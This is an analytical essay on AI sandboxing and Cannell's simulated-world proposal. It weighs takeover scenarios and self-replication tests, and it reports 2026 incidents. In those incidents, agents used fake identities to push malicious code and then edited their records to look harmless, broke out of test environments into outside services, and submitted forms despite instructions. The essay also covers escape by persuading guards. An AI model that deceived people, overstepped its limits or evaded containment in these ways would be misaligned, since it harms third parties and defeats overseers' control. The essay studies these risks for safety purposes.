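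### What an ignorant system would cost

Published methods for removing a narrow area of knowledge use little compute. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* takes less than 1 percent of training compute, and the method of Shilov and colleagues takes 5 to 6 percent. Neither figure is a guide to how much compute it would take to remove most of what people have written.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) offers an indirect clue. It studies the filters that developers use to discard low-quality web pages, and finds that with enough computing power, training without a filter can work best. If large models can benefit even from text that developers usually discard, they would probably lose a great deal without most of the good text. Repeating the remaining text would not make up for the loss. The paper cites earlier work which found that extra passes over the same data bring diminishing returns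 after about four. Four passes over talkie's 260 billion word fragments of old English text would come to about a trillion, or one-fourteenth of what DeepSeek's base model trained on.

Cannell thinks human knowledge can be kept out of AGI experiments with almost no extra training. If a laboratory needs *N* training runs to arrive at a working design, he argues, it could do all of them in simulated worlds and then train the finished design on modern knowledge. That makes *N* + 1 runs instead of *N*. If *N* is twenty, the extra run adds 5 percent.

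A critic objected that data would be the main expense. Developers can give an ordinary model the whole internet, but a simulated agent would learn from it about humans, machine learning and simulations. The critic thought that to replace it, developers would have to simulate a population of agents producing their own culture, for years of simulated time at least and far longer if the agents learned as slowly as current AI does.

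Cannell replied that the builders would not have to produce a dataset, because an agent learns from its own life in the simulated world. He expects AGI to need the equivalent of about twenty years of experience, which a hundred copies could gain in about 73 days if they shared what they learned. The builders could write the world's history and books themselves instead of waiting for a culture to develop. He would keep out only modern knowledge and anything else that would not fit the world, because keeping out all outside information would make any simulation impossible.

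Cannell supported the twenty-year figure with OpenAI's VPT, an agent that he says reached expert human level in Minecraft after the equivalent of ten years of human play. But VPT learned largely from videos of people playing the game, so it shows what agents can do with human data. Dreamer, which found diamonds in Minecraft without such recordings, is better evidence for his position, though playing Minecraft requires far less than general intelligence.

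The figure of one extra run also depends on the other runs taking place in simulated worlds anyway. When Cannell made the argument, he asked his critic to forget about language models and picture DeepMind's work, in which agents moved from Atari games to Minecraft and would go on to richer worlds. A laboratory on that path would have little to change, but one that builds language models would have to start again with a different kind of system and pay for all *N* runs as well as the extra one.

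Cannell concedes that the extra cost would be higher if historical or fantasy worlds were worse places to train than modern ones, but he sees no reason why they would be, since the human brain has barely changed in a few thousand years. This is hard to reconcile with his village argument, in which a genius born around 400 BCE achieves little for lack of modern knowledge. The two claims are consistent only if the simulated runs serve to choose a good design, and the design gains most of its ability in the final run. In that case, the laboratory would have tested the design on agents much less capable than the one it finally builds.

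Counting training runs also leaves out the revenue a laboratory would earn along the way. A company that trains language models can sell each one while it works on the next. Few customers would buy agents with the knowledge of 1000 BC, so unless something like Helm-Burger's games sold well, a company following Cannell's plan would have to pay for years of experiments before it had a product.

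## What live internet access adds to the danger

A laboratory that decides withholding human knowledge from a system has too many drawbacks can still disconnect the system from the internet. Safety would then depend heavily on premise 4, that catastrophic harm needs channels to the outside world and that the sandbox removes them. Judging this premise requires separating what an internet connection lets a system read from what it lets the system do.

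### Reading

Developers often report a model's score on the same test with and without tools such as web search. The difference roughly measures how much the web adds to what the model has already learned.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions, mostly academic. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent when it could search the web, open pages and run code, according to figures that Anthropic released in April 2026 and that an online page, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, summarizes. The model therefore reached 88 percent of its higher score without internet access. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 went from 49.8 to 57.9 percent, according to the website AllThings.How. DeepSeek's V4-Pro gained more, going from 42.7 to 60 percent, according to the company's own figures, reproduced in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

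Mythos Preview did about as well without tools as GPT-6 Astra did with tools five months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 57.2 percent for the newer model. The companies ran the test differently, so a gap of a point or two means little.

Some of the gain in these figures probably came from running code, which needs no internet. But the exam also leaves out questions that a quick search could answer, so it understates what search is worth. BrowseComp, an OpenAI test, uses questions whose answers were chosen to be hard to find online. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5 percent on it, while o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 that could not browse, scored about 10 percent. Some of that gap comes from nearly two years of progress, but few models would memorise such obscure facts.

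For a language model, the web mostly adds obscure or recent information, such as who maintains a particular program this month. A plan to deceive someone or break into something may depend on such details. A saved copy of the web would supply some of them, but it would go out of date.

An agent brought up with the knowledge of 1000 BC would gain far more from the same cached web, once it had learned to read the pages. It would learn from them about computers, laboratories and the people who run them, which would remove Cannell's safeguard.

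Reading the live internet is also a weak form of action, because fetching a page means sending a request to someone else's machine, and that request can carry information out. Live sites also hold things that no public archive has copied. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government health portal. A cached copy of the web would not have included those files, and opening them was an intrusion even if the agent changed nothing.

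### What a takeover would require

The best-known takeover scenario is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. An AI gets internet access and orders biological molecules by email. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to combine them. The result is a microscopic factory that builds self-copying machines, which spread through the air and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a sufficiently powerful AI could do.

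Karnofsky's scenario in Cold Takes requires only human-level ability. In the version he considers the default, companies put AIs to work throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps giving them control of robots, vehicles and military drones, so the AIs do not have to break out of anything. They mostly behave well while their numbers grow. They need a "headquarters", meaning property where they can run servers that nobody will shut down. Human allies could rent it for them, a government could make a deal with them, or they could threaten a politician or the head of a company. From there they would earn money, buy computers and develop weapons, until attacking them looked as risky as attacking a small country does today.

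The two scenarios share most of their steps.

| Step | Needs a live connection? | Possible substitute in a sealed sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Getting money | Yes | Owners who sell the system's work and spend the proceeds on it |
| Getting more computing power | Yes, beyond the sandbox's own machines | Owners who add machines |
| Hiring or deceiving people | Yes, if they are strangers | Staff who read the output |
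| Entering other computer systems | Yes | Staff who install software the system wrote |
| Running copies elsewhere | Yes | Someone who carries the model out |
| Making weapons or machines | Yes, to place orders or control equipment | People who build from the system's designs |

Every substitute in the last column is a person, so Premise 4 is nearly true of the network but less true of the sandbox as a whole.

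Yudkowsky thinks contact with such people would be enough for an AI much smarter than they are. MIRI's published list includes dangerous systems that need no network, such as one that people have authorised to build the machines and one that can manipulate anybody it exchanges messages with. Yudkowsky adds that just producing outputs for people to look at is probably enough, especially if the AI has trained on masses of internet text and has not somehow been kept ignorant of where its code and training came from. So he accepts that the ignorance Cannell wants would make escape harder. He writes that boxing "can only work on relatively weak AGIs". He does not say how weak, but a human-level system might qualify.

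### Objections to the scenarios

The nanotechnology is the weakest part of Yudkowsky's scenario. Nobody has built the kind of machine he describes, and titotal, who also disputed his claim about the falling apple, argued in a 2023 post that laboratories had made very little progress towards one. The argument from measurement applies here too, since an AI that could not test its designs would have to get them right by calculation alone.

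Yudkowsky notes that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he has heard this less often since DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes. AlphaFold overturned a common assumption about what computers could predict, but it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already measured, and nobody has such a collection for self-copying machines.

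A human-level AI could not simply follow this plan. Many thousands of chemists and biologists have email accounts and can order molecules, and none of them has built such a factory.

Karnofsky's scenario does not depend on any one invention, so its critics have to look at how long things take and who might interfere. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, written by a self-described non-specialist, points out that inventions become products only after prototypes, manufacturing, trials and regulatory approval, while competitors lobby against them. A large workforce also needs managing, and a commodity trading firm that suddenly received a million new employees would have to work out what each should do. Even a thousand office workers are not easy to organise, though a million drones watching a city might be fairly easy.

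The same author expects rival states to intervene, perhaps by attacking a country that seemed about to build human-level AI. Governments would probably have been involved from the start because of the cost. At the 2021 price of about one dollar for 10^17 operations, the 10^30 operations in Karnofsky's calculation would cost about $10 trillion, then about a tenth of the world's annual output. Computing has been getting cheaper, so the cost in 2036 could be much lower.

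These are good reasons to expect events to unfold more slowly and messily, but they do not rule out a takeover, and the author still finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible. Governments that feared attack might build fortified research sites with their own power supplies, and these would be well suited to serve as a headquarters for the AIs inside.

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky also considers whether AIs belonging to different companies and countries would keep one another in check. He argues that they would not if they cooperated against people, since the outcome would then depend on each side's total strength. That is true, but he assumes that they would cooperate. He also expects some warning signs but doubts that people would react in time, because populations on the verge of civil war can go from peace to fighting quickly.

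A simpler objection is that billions of people already have a live connection, some of them wish others harm, and none has taken over the world with it. Even well-funded teams have fallen far short. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military intelligence released in 2017, at about $10 billion, which is enormous but not catastrophic in the sense used here. One human-level AI with a browser should be about as dangerous as one more skilled hacker. The comparison no longer holds when the AI can run as a very large number of copies, which is why Karnofsky emphasizes copies so much.

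People disagree partly about whether to count the steps in a takeover or the routes through each step. Suppose a takeover needs five steps, and each has an even chance of success. All five succeed with probability 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. If there are instead three independent ways to carry out each step, each with an even chance of working, then each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5^3 = 0.875, and all five succeed with probability 0.875^5, or about 51 percent.

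These figures are invented, and real routes would not be independent, because a government that had caught one attempt would be looking for the next. But they show why cutting the connection differs from making one step harder. A connected AI can try another route when the first one fails, but if a necessary step has no route at all, the plan's chance of success is zero.

### AISI's runs with the internet switched on

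The clearest evidence of what current models do with internet access comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. In July 2026, it gave agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the testers had left the internet on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour. Seven models made 122 runs, and in 10 of them agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

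| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21 percent rate (nine of 43 runs) is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent and the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts.

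In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the change. After someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that alert people, rather than a technical barrier, had stopped them.

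Some early steps were easy for the agents, who created accounts, contacted strangers and exchanged messages with other agents. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six companies that give computers internet names or relay traffic to them, and got past four checks meant to keep out bots. The agents had more trouble getting a person to do something harmful, at least when that person was an experienced programmer reviewing a stranger's code.

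The agents were trying to finish their exercise, and nothing suggests they were trying to take over anything. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told them not to deceive people. Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

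It is unclear how far the agents understood what they were doing. According to iTnews, the agent in the worst case reasoned that it was probably dealing with the real GitHub, the site where the project kept its code. But it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise, after it picked out two unconnected people through coincidental matches in names and addresses. An agent that can reach real people can therefore harm them by mistake.

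AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. No agent had broken out of the sandbox, because the testers had opened the connection themselves. If the connection had been closed, none of the 19 actions would have been possible, although the models would have been just as knowledgeable and persistent.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing firm disclosed similar cases on the same day as AISI, and that some of the attempts to compromise outside systems had succeeded. Newer models have since behaved better. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models detected that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts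 to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Copying itself

An AI that could install copies of itself on outside machines would be much harder to switch off. In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which tests the parts of this ability separately: obtaining money and computers, getting hold of the model's own weights, installing them on another machine, and keeping the copy running.

The strongest model in that study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when allowed ten attempts. That standard is lower than it sounds, because a model that succeeds on only 7 percent of single attempts has a 52 percent chance (1 − 0.93^10) of succeeding at least once in ten. But the standard is sensible if nobody notices the failures. Models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy weights past simple security. They had more trouble with identity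 checks and with setting up copies that would keep running.

By the end of 2025, AISI was reporting success rates of about 60 percent on its self-replication tests, up from 5 percent in 2023. It cautioned that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and said it had not seen one try to copy itself spontaneously. Outside a controlled test, a bank might investigate a model's payments or a cloud company might close its account. A model would also have to complete every step in sequence, whereas the tests mostly measure the steps separately. The models of 2026 are considerably more capable than the ones AISI tested, so the success rates are probably out of date, but these obstacles remain.

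### What a connection does not supply

People can get instructions from the internet more easily than they can get skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with a harmless virus, on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters off.

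Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. In total, 144 of the 153 participants failed, even though they all had search engines, online textbooks and videos, up to 156 hours of laboratory time, and materials bought for them.

AI seemed to help with some of the work. 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, and the AI group tended to get further through the procedures overall. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and it was hard for novices to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful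 than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

The trial was too small to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. There were so few successes that they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. The models are also old. Participants began in June 2025 with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. Both groups had internet access, so the trial could not measure how much the internet itself contributed.

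The trial does count against the idea that information on the web turns directly into dangerous physical work. But its rules barred the novices from emailing anyone or posting questions on forums, whereas an AI with live internet access could try to hire an experienced biologist. It would have to pay the biologist and either deceive them or win them over, and a biologist is more likely than a novice to recognise a dangerous request.

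An AI might also need no human hands where laboratories have automated their equipment. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, describes a powerful AI that has no body but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He adds that it may be limited by how fast the physical world responds. For example, thinking a hundred times as fast as a person would not make cells divide any faster. Internet access would also let the AI control only equipment that someone had already put online.

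### Harm without a connection

If a sealed AI designs a drug, a bridge or a program and people use it, any flaw in the design has effects outside the sandbox, even if the flaw is accidental. Between 1985 and 1987, faulty software in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that needed no internet connection, contributed to at least six massive overdoses of radiation, and several patients died.

Deliberate sabotage would be harder to catch, because the AI would choose flaws that reviewers tend to miss. In the list that MIRI published, Yudkowsky argues that people cannot tell from an AI's output alone whether its consequences will be good. He gives the example of someone from the thirteenth century, who could study the complete design of an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold. This is less of a worry with a human-level AI, since experts in the same field would understand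 its designs. But Yudkowsky points out that even if a human only as clever as themselves were trying to fool them, people could not promise to catch everything.

The risk also grows with the amount of work the system does. Suppose it plants one flaw in each of 500 programs, and reviewers catch 99 percent of such flaws. The chance that they catch all 500 is 0.99^500, or less than 1 percent. One missed flaw would rarely be a catastrophe, but it might be if the program ran a power grid or was used to train the next AI.

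Reviewers can do better where a computer can check the work. A formal mathematical proof passes or fails the checker regardless of who wrote it. No program can certify a new drug's safety this way, so people have to test it slowly and on a small scale first.

A system with neither human knowledge nor internet access is the safest case here too. An agent that has never heard of power grids cannot plan to sabotage one, and if its builders only want to study its behaviour, nobody has to use anything it makes. The risk grows with the value of its work, because a laboratory that wants the system to cover its costs has to take the results out of the sandbox.

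Somebody could also steal the model. The hypothetical model's 100 billion one-byte weights would take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on a thumb drive, so a dishonest employee could carry them out of a building with no internet connection. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, some of which rely on bribing staff or getting physical access to the machines. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky counts better information security among four priorities for handling human-level AI.

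The AI need not take part in the theft or know about it. The thief could connect the stolen copy to the internet, run as many more copies as the available hardware allowed, and teach it whatever its makers had left out.

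## Whether the sandbox stays closed

Premise 5, that the sandbox stays closed, can fail if the builders made a mistake, the AI persuades somebody to let it out, its owners decide to connect it, or somebody steals the model. Theft is possible even if the sandbox has no technical fault.

### The breaches of 2026

In 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic acted on outside computers without permission. Some of these agents were in an environment that was connected to the internet the whole time, so they did not escape, although people often call all of these cases escapes.

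| Agents | State of the environment | What they did outside | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, in cybersecurity tests from April | Open by mistake | Broke into three organisations | Halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some training |
| OpenAI's, in a cybersecurity test in July | Closed, then breached | Broke into Hugging Face and four other services | Paused part of its training for two weeks |
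| OpenAI's, in a training run on 20 September | Closed except for a mistake in the settings | Contacted an outside chatbot | Paused its most advanced training until 1 October |
| Anthropic's, in web tests and internal use, reported in October | Open on purpose | Submitted forms and got round limits on websites | Restricted live internet access in its tests |

Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had set up its cybersecurity tests wrongly, so that three models reached real organisations. A malicious program published by one of them, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. These cases show that a leading AI company can accidentally run dangerous tests in an open environment. They are little evidence of how strong a sandbox can be, since the models were not in a working one. AISI's testers, by contrast, deliberately left the internet on in the exercise that led to 19 unsanctioned actions.

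The July breach at OpenAI is a better test of premise 5. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*, the agents used a previously unknown bug to leave their testing environment while trying to get answers to a cybersecurity exam. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which it does not name. METR, which investigated independently, thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. It also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so the barriers between agents had failed too.

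The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If an agent had been trying to install copies of itself elsewhere, it would have had a week's head start.

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models were running without their usual safety guardrails because OpenAI had intended them to stay in the sandbox. The models that got out were therefore less restrained than the ones customers use.

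OpenAI reduced the number of outside connections after July, but on 20 September another agent got out of a training run that was supposed to have no internet access and reached another company's chatbot. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI attributes the breach to a configuration mistake. Contacting a chatbot does little harm, but OpenAI had missed this gap despite having two months to look for ones like it. ETV Bharat also lists Google among the companies affected by such incidents.

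### What the breaches mean for an ignorant agent

Every model in these cases had learned from public text. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could program, knew how companies test AI, and had probably read about Hugging Face many times. Their behaviour therefore does not refute Cannell's claim, which covers only agents kept from learning such things.

The breaches still weaken premise 5. A simulated world runs on ordinary computers, and if engineers set them up wrongly, the same gap exists whatever agent is inside. Agents differ only in how likely they are to find the gap and be able to use it.

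The chance that an agent escapes the sandbox depends partly on its tools. OpenAI's agents had to be able to write and run programs, because the test was about hacking. An agent in a simbox could do only what its simulated body can do, such as walk, speak and pick things up. To reach the computer running the simulation, it would have to find a combination of ordinary movements that exploited a flaw in the simulation. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents found a combination that broke the rules of their game, but running commands on the host computer would be much harder, and an agent with no concept of a computer would have no reason to try.

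The agents of 2026 could also try to get outside a sandbox without any wish to escape. In a July 2026 post, OpenAI described a new model that could work towards an objective for a long time through repeated attempts. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside it. One example came from a task unrelated to security, which was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

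Cannell might object that a persistent but uninformed villager would simply keep working on the village's problems. This is true as long as the solutions lie inside the village. Simbox builders would therefore do well to avoid tasks that the agents cannot solve legitimately.

A simbox may also be easier to keep closed because there is less to check. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) describes a post by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who complained that people kept asking why the company couldn't just disconnect its models. He explained that training runs need many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly build, change and test the environments. Suppose they make 5,000 changes a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving a gap. The chance of a year without a gap is 0.9999^5,000, or about 61 percent. With 50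 changes a year, it would be 99.5 percent.

A small laboratory running one simulated world might keep it closed more reliably than a large company running thousands of environments. But Cannell's plan would be larger than that if it needed a hundred copies in separate worlds and twenty training runs.

### Whether anyone could prove a sandbox safe

Some writers argue that containment is mathematically impossible, however careful people are. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016) presents the best-known version of this argument. It starts with a best case, in which people have written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language, and examines whether containment would then be certain to succeed.

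Their answer depends on the halting problem, which is the problem of telling, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Turing proved that no general procedure can do this. The argument about containment can be put in four steps:

1. Suppose a program called *Check* can examine any other program, always finishes, and always says correctly whether running that program would harm people.
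2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, *P*, that first runs *T* on *I*, which is harmless in itself, and then does something harmful if *T* ever stops.
3. *P* harms people if *T* stops on *I*, and otherwise it does not. So *Check*(*P*) = "harmful" exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
4. *Check* could therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Turing showed that nothing can, so *Check* cannot exist.

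The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but he also notes that the result concerns arbitrary programs. He gives noughts and crosses as an example of a program that people can verify completely from its code. The same theorem applies to accounting software, which people use even though no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary accounting program will ever stop.

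A laboratory can also use a weaker checker that returns "safe", "harmful" or "don't know" for each program. If the laboratory refuses to run the "don't know" programs, it will reject some harmless ones, but the theorem does not prevent this policy from working. The laboratory can also switch every program off after a week. The question then becomes whether *P* does harm within a fixed number of steps, which a computer could always answer in principle.

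Most importantly for premise 5, a sandbox takes away the program's means of doing harm, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. In the proof, *P* can do harm as soon as *T* stops, and the difficulty is telling in advance whether *T* will stop. A sandbox that works prevents the harm whether or not *T* stops. Whether it works depends on the sandbox's own software, which is one particular program that people can study.

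In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, behaves exactly as its specification requires. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took around twenty person-years. Linux, on which most AI training runs, has tens of millions of lines. At the same rate, verifying 20 million lines would take about 46,000 person-years, and large programs are harder to verify per line than small ones. AI may make this work much faster. But such a proof holds only if the hardware works as its makers describe, and it doesn't rule out a wrong setting or an employee who lets the AI out.

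### What comes out through the window

In a 2010 paper, *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers considered building advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He concluded that a truly leakproof world was "impossible, or perhaps pointless". An AI can be useful or interesting only if it affects people, who must at least be able to observe it. Once they observe it, information has left the simulation and can influence what they do next.

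Chalmers still thought that builders should start with simulated worlds, give the first systems no knowledge of our world, and avoid leaving clues that theirs is virtual. He admitted that the systems might suspect it anyway, as some people have suspected of ours. Cannell proposed something similar twelve years later. Both want information to flow out of the simulation but not into it, which protects the builders only if that information cannot lead them to do something foolish.

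The amount of information that leaves the sandbox depends on what the builders observe. If they see only whether a group of agents survived the winter, they receive one bit. If they read the agents' thoughts and conversations all day, they receive far more. A laboratory that wants to study deception or kindness needs the fuller record, but the agents could most easily influence the people who read it.

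### Talking somebody round

Yudkowsky tried to show by experiment that an AI could persuade a person to release it. He played the AI in a private online chat, and another person played the gatekeeper, who could let it out. In one game, the gatekeeper bet $20 and Yudkowsky bet nothing. He won, according to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. The page also says he did not win by offering the gatekeeper $21 to concede.

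These games are the most direct evidence about a human-level persuader, because a human played the AI, but they are very weak evidence. By his own account, Yudkowsky played five and won three. If every game had the same chance of success, three wins in five would be consistent with any chance from about 15 to 95 percent. He has kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether the same approach would work on anyone else. The gatekeepers were volunteers who found the subject interesting and had only a bet to lose by giving in, while a real gatekeeper could lose a job or believe that opening the sandbox might kill people.

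The games also gave the AI advantages that Cannell's agents would lack. Yudkowsky knew about AI safety, money, the internet and the person he was talking to. He also knew that the AI he was playing was in a box. And the gatekeeper had agreed to talk to him, while the people running a simbox would only watch.

A case from Google suggests that a system far less capable than Yudkowsky can win the sympathy of somebody who works with it. In June 2022, Google put an engineer, Blake Lemoine, on leave after he published conversations with its language model LaMDA, which he had come to believe was sentient. He had also invited a lawyer to represent it. LaMDA was well below human level and had no plan to win him over. Lemoine broke his employer's rules on the model's behalf, though he did not open a sandbox. An agent in a simulated world could arouse the same sympathy without knowing anybody was watching,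 and people who had followed its life for years might think it wrong to switch it off.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more convincing, because people can say they have changed their minds when they haven't. Current systems seem to have passed the human standard at persuasion, which is also a problem for premise 1.

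The study still does not measure how likely a guard is to open a sandbox. Donating is legal and respectable, and people asked to donate have usually had no warning about whoever is asking. A guard knows that the AI may be manipulating them, has orders to refuse, and can go home and think about it. These differences could easily outweigh a threefold advantage. On the other hand, an AI in a sandbox may have months to try to persuade the same few people, while a canvasser has minutes.

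A laboratory can make it harder for the AI to talk its way out by requiring two employees to open the sandbox together, even if no employee becomes harder to persuade. Suppose twenty employees can each open the sandbox alone, and the AI has a 2 percent chance of persuading each of them in a year. The chance that it persuades at least one is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent. If it must persuade at least two, the chance falls to about 6 percent. But these figures assume that each employee decides independently. Colleagues who share an office and beliefs may find the same argument convincing, particularly if one of them repeats it to the others.

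### Opening the sandbox on purpose

According to the page that recounts Yudkowsky's game, readers often mistake its main argument for one about clever manipulation. On the page's account, people could stop an AI from affecting the world, for example by burying the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and keeping everybody away, but the AI would then be "safe, but useless", because it could not cure a disease or invent anything for anyone.

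The paper then describes an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, whose job is to turn its ideas into new technology. If the technology is beyond what people could invent, Alice will have to do many things she does not understand, and the AI can act in the world through her. Even if she is loyal, careful and impossible to bribe, she might build something that works against her.

This argument is strong if the AI is much smarter than Alice, but weaker if the AI is at human level, because Alice could then have other experts check most of its plans before acting on them.

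There are also options between complete safety and full usefulness, though the argument makes the choice sound all-or-nothing. Suppose Alice lists 1,024 materials that chemists already know to be harmless and asks which would make the best battery. The AI's answer carries only 10 bits, and the worst it can do is waste her time by naming a poor material. That is much less useful than a design for a new battery, but a laboratory willing to progress slowly could still do a good deal of worthwhile work this way.

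Kaj Sotala, who has written on how to respond to catastrophic risks from AI, objected that most laboratories would not be content with an AI kept in a sandbox. He was discussing a plan to use an AI only as a tool, give it little ability to model people and never connect it to the internet. He agreed that this should keep the AI contained in most cases, but he worried that owners would have "immense incentives" to give it more general abilities and let it act by itself.

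Two of his examples are about speed. Trading programs make decisions in fractions of a second, so a firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would lose money to firms that didn't. Armed forces have been moving from weapons that need a human order to fire to weapons that fire unless a human supervisor stops them. In some defence systems, the supervisor has only a few seconds to object. He expects the same pressure wherever the stakes are high and rivals can gain by acting first.

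Others might open the sandbox for reasons that have little to do with profit. Sotala repeats James Miller's point that someone who is dying or losing a war could rationally release even a dangerous AI if they cared most about their own survival and thought the AI had a small chance of saving them. Some designers might think that an advanced mind ought to be free. Strict confinement therefore works only if everyone practises it, because a careful laboratory makes only its own AI safe.

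Cannell wants the sandbox only for testing designs, so the agents in it would not have to cure diseases or earn money. This is a good reply to the charge of uselessness. It also makes premise 5 easier to satisfy, because the sandbox needs to stay closed only while the tests last. Yampolskiy reports that researchers generally agree that restricting what an AI can do is at best a temporary measure, which is compatible with Cannell's plan.

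Cannell's reply answers Sotala less well. Testing takes time, and a laboratory behind its rivals will be tempted to test less or to connect its agents to the internet before the tests are finished. Cannell's plan also ends with releasing a system that has modern knowledge and access to the outside world. The sandbox protects people from the test agents, but it would not protect them from the released system if the tests missed something.

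The website calls the idea that companies would keep an advanced AI in a box "rather quaint", because developers connect their systems to email, calendars and the web as fast as they can. It adds that even when a model has no internet access during training, the computers that train it usually do. This account is still right for released products, but OpenAI and Anthropic both changed direction on training and testing in October 2026.

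### The return to offline training

Anthropic was the first to restrict internet access, after reviewing how its models had behaved on the web. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* carries a news agency's summary of the company's 9 October report. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a scientific tool on a university's website and then ran commands on the university's server. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before submitting it. In one run, a model sent invented information to the police through a tip form, and the receiving system marked it as spam. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies, and Anthropic notified them and briefed the White House.

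Anthropic called the effects minimal and said the cases were much less severe than those it had reported in July and September. They are still troubling in a different way, because they came from ordinary work. Some happened in the company's internal use of Claude (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). An agent has no reason to attack anything when it is filling in a form, whereas in a hacking exercise it has at least some excuse for attacking whatever it finds.

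The company then extended its limits on live internet access across its internal evaluations, until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It dropped some public tests and moved others offline. It also began to remove or repair training environments that had rewarded models for getting round restrictions. Its new tools for detecting and blocking such behaviour stopped all the reported cases. But engineers can build tools to stop cases they already know about, so this is weaker evidence that the tools would stop behaviour nobody has seen yet. Anthropic said that training models to behave well may not be enough without restricted access and monitoring.

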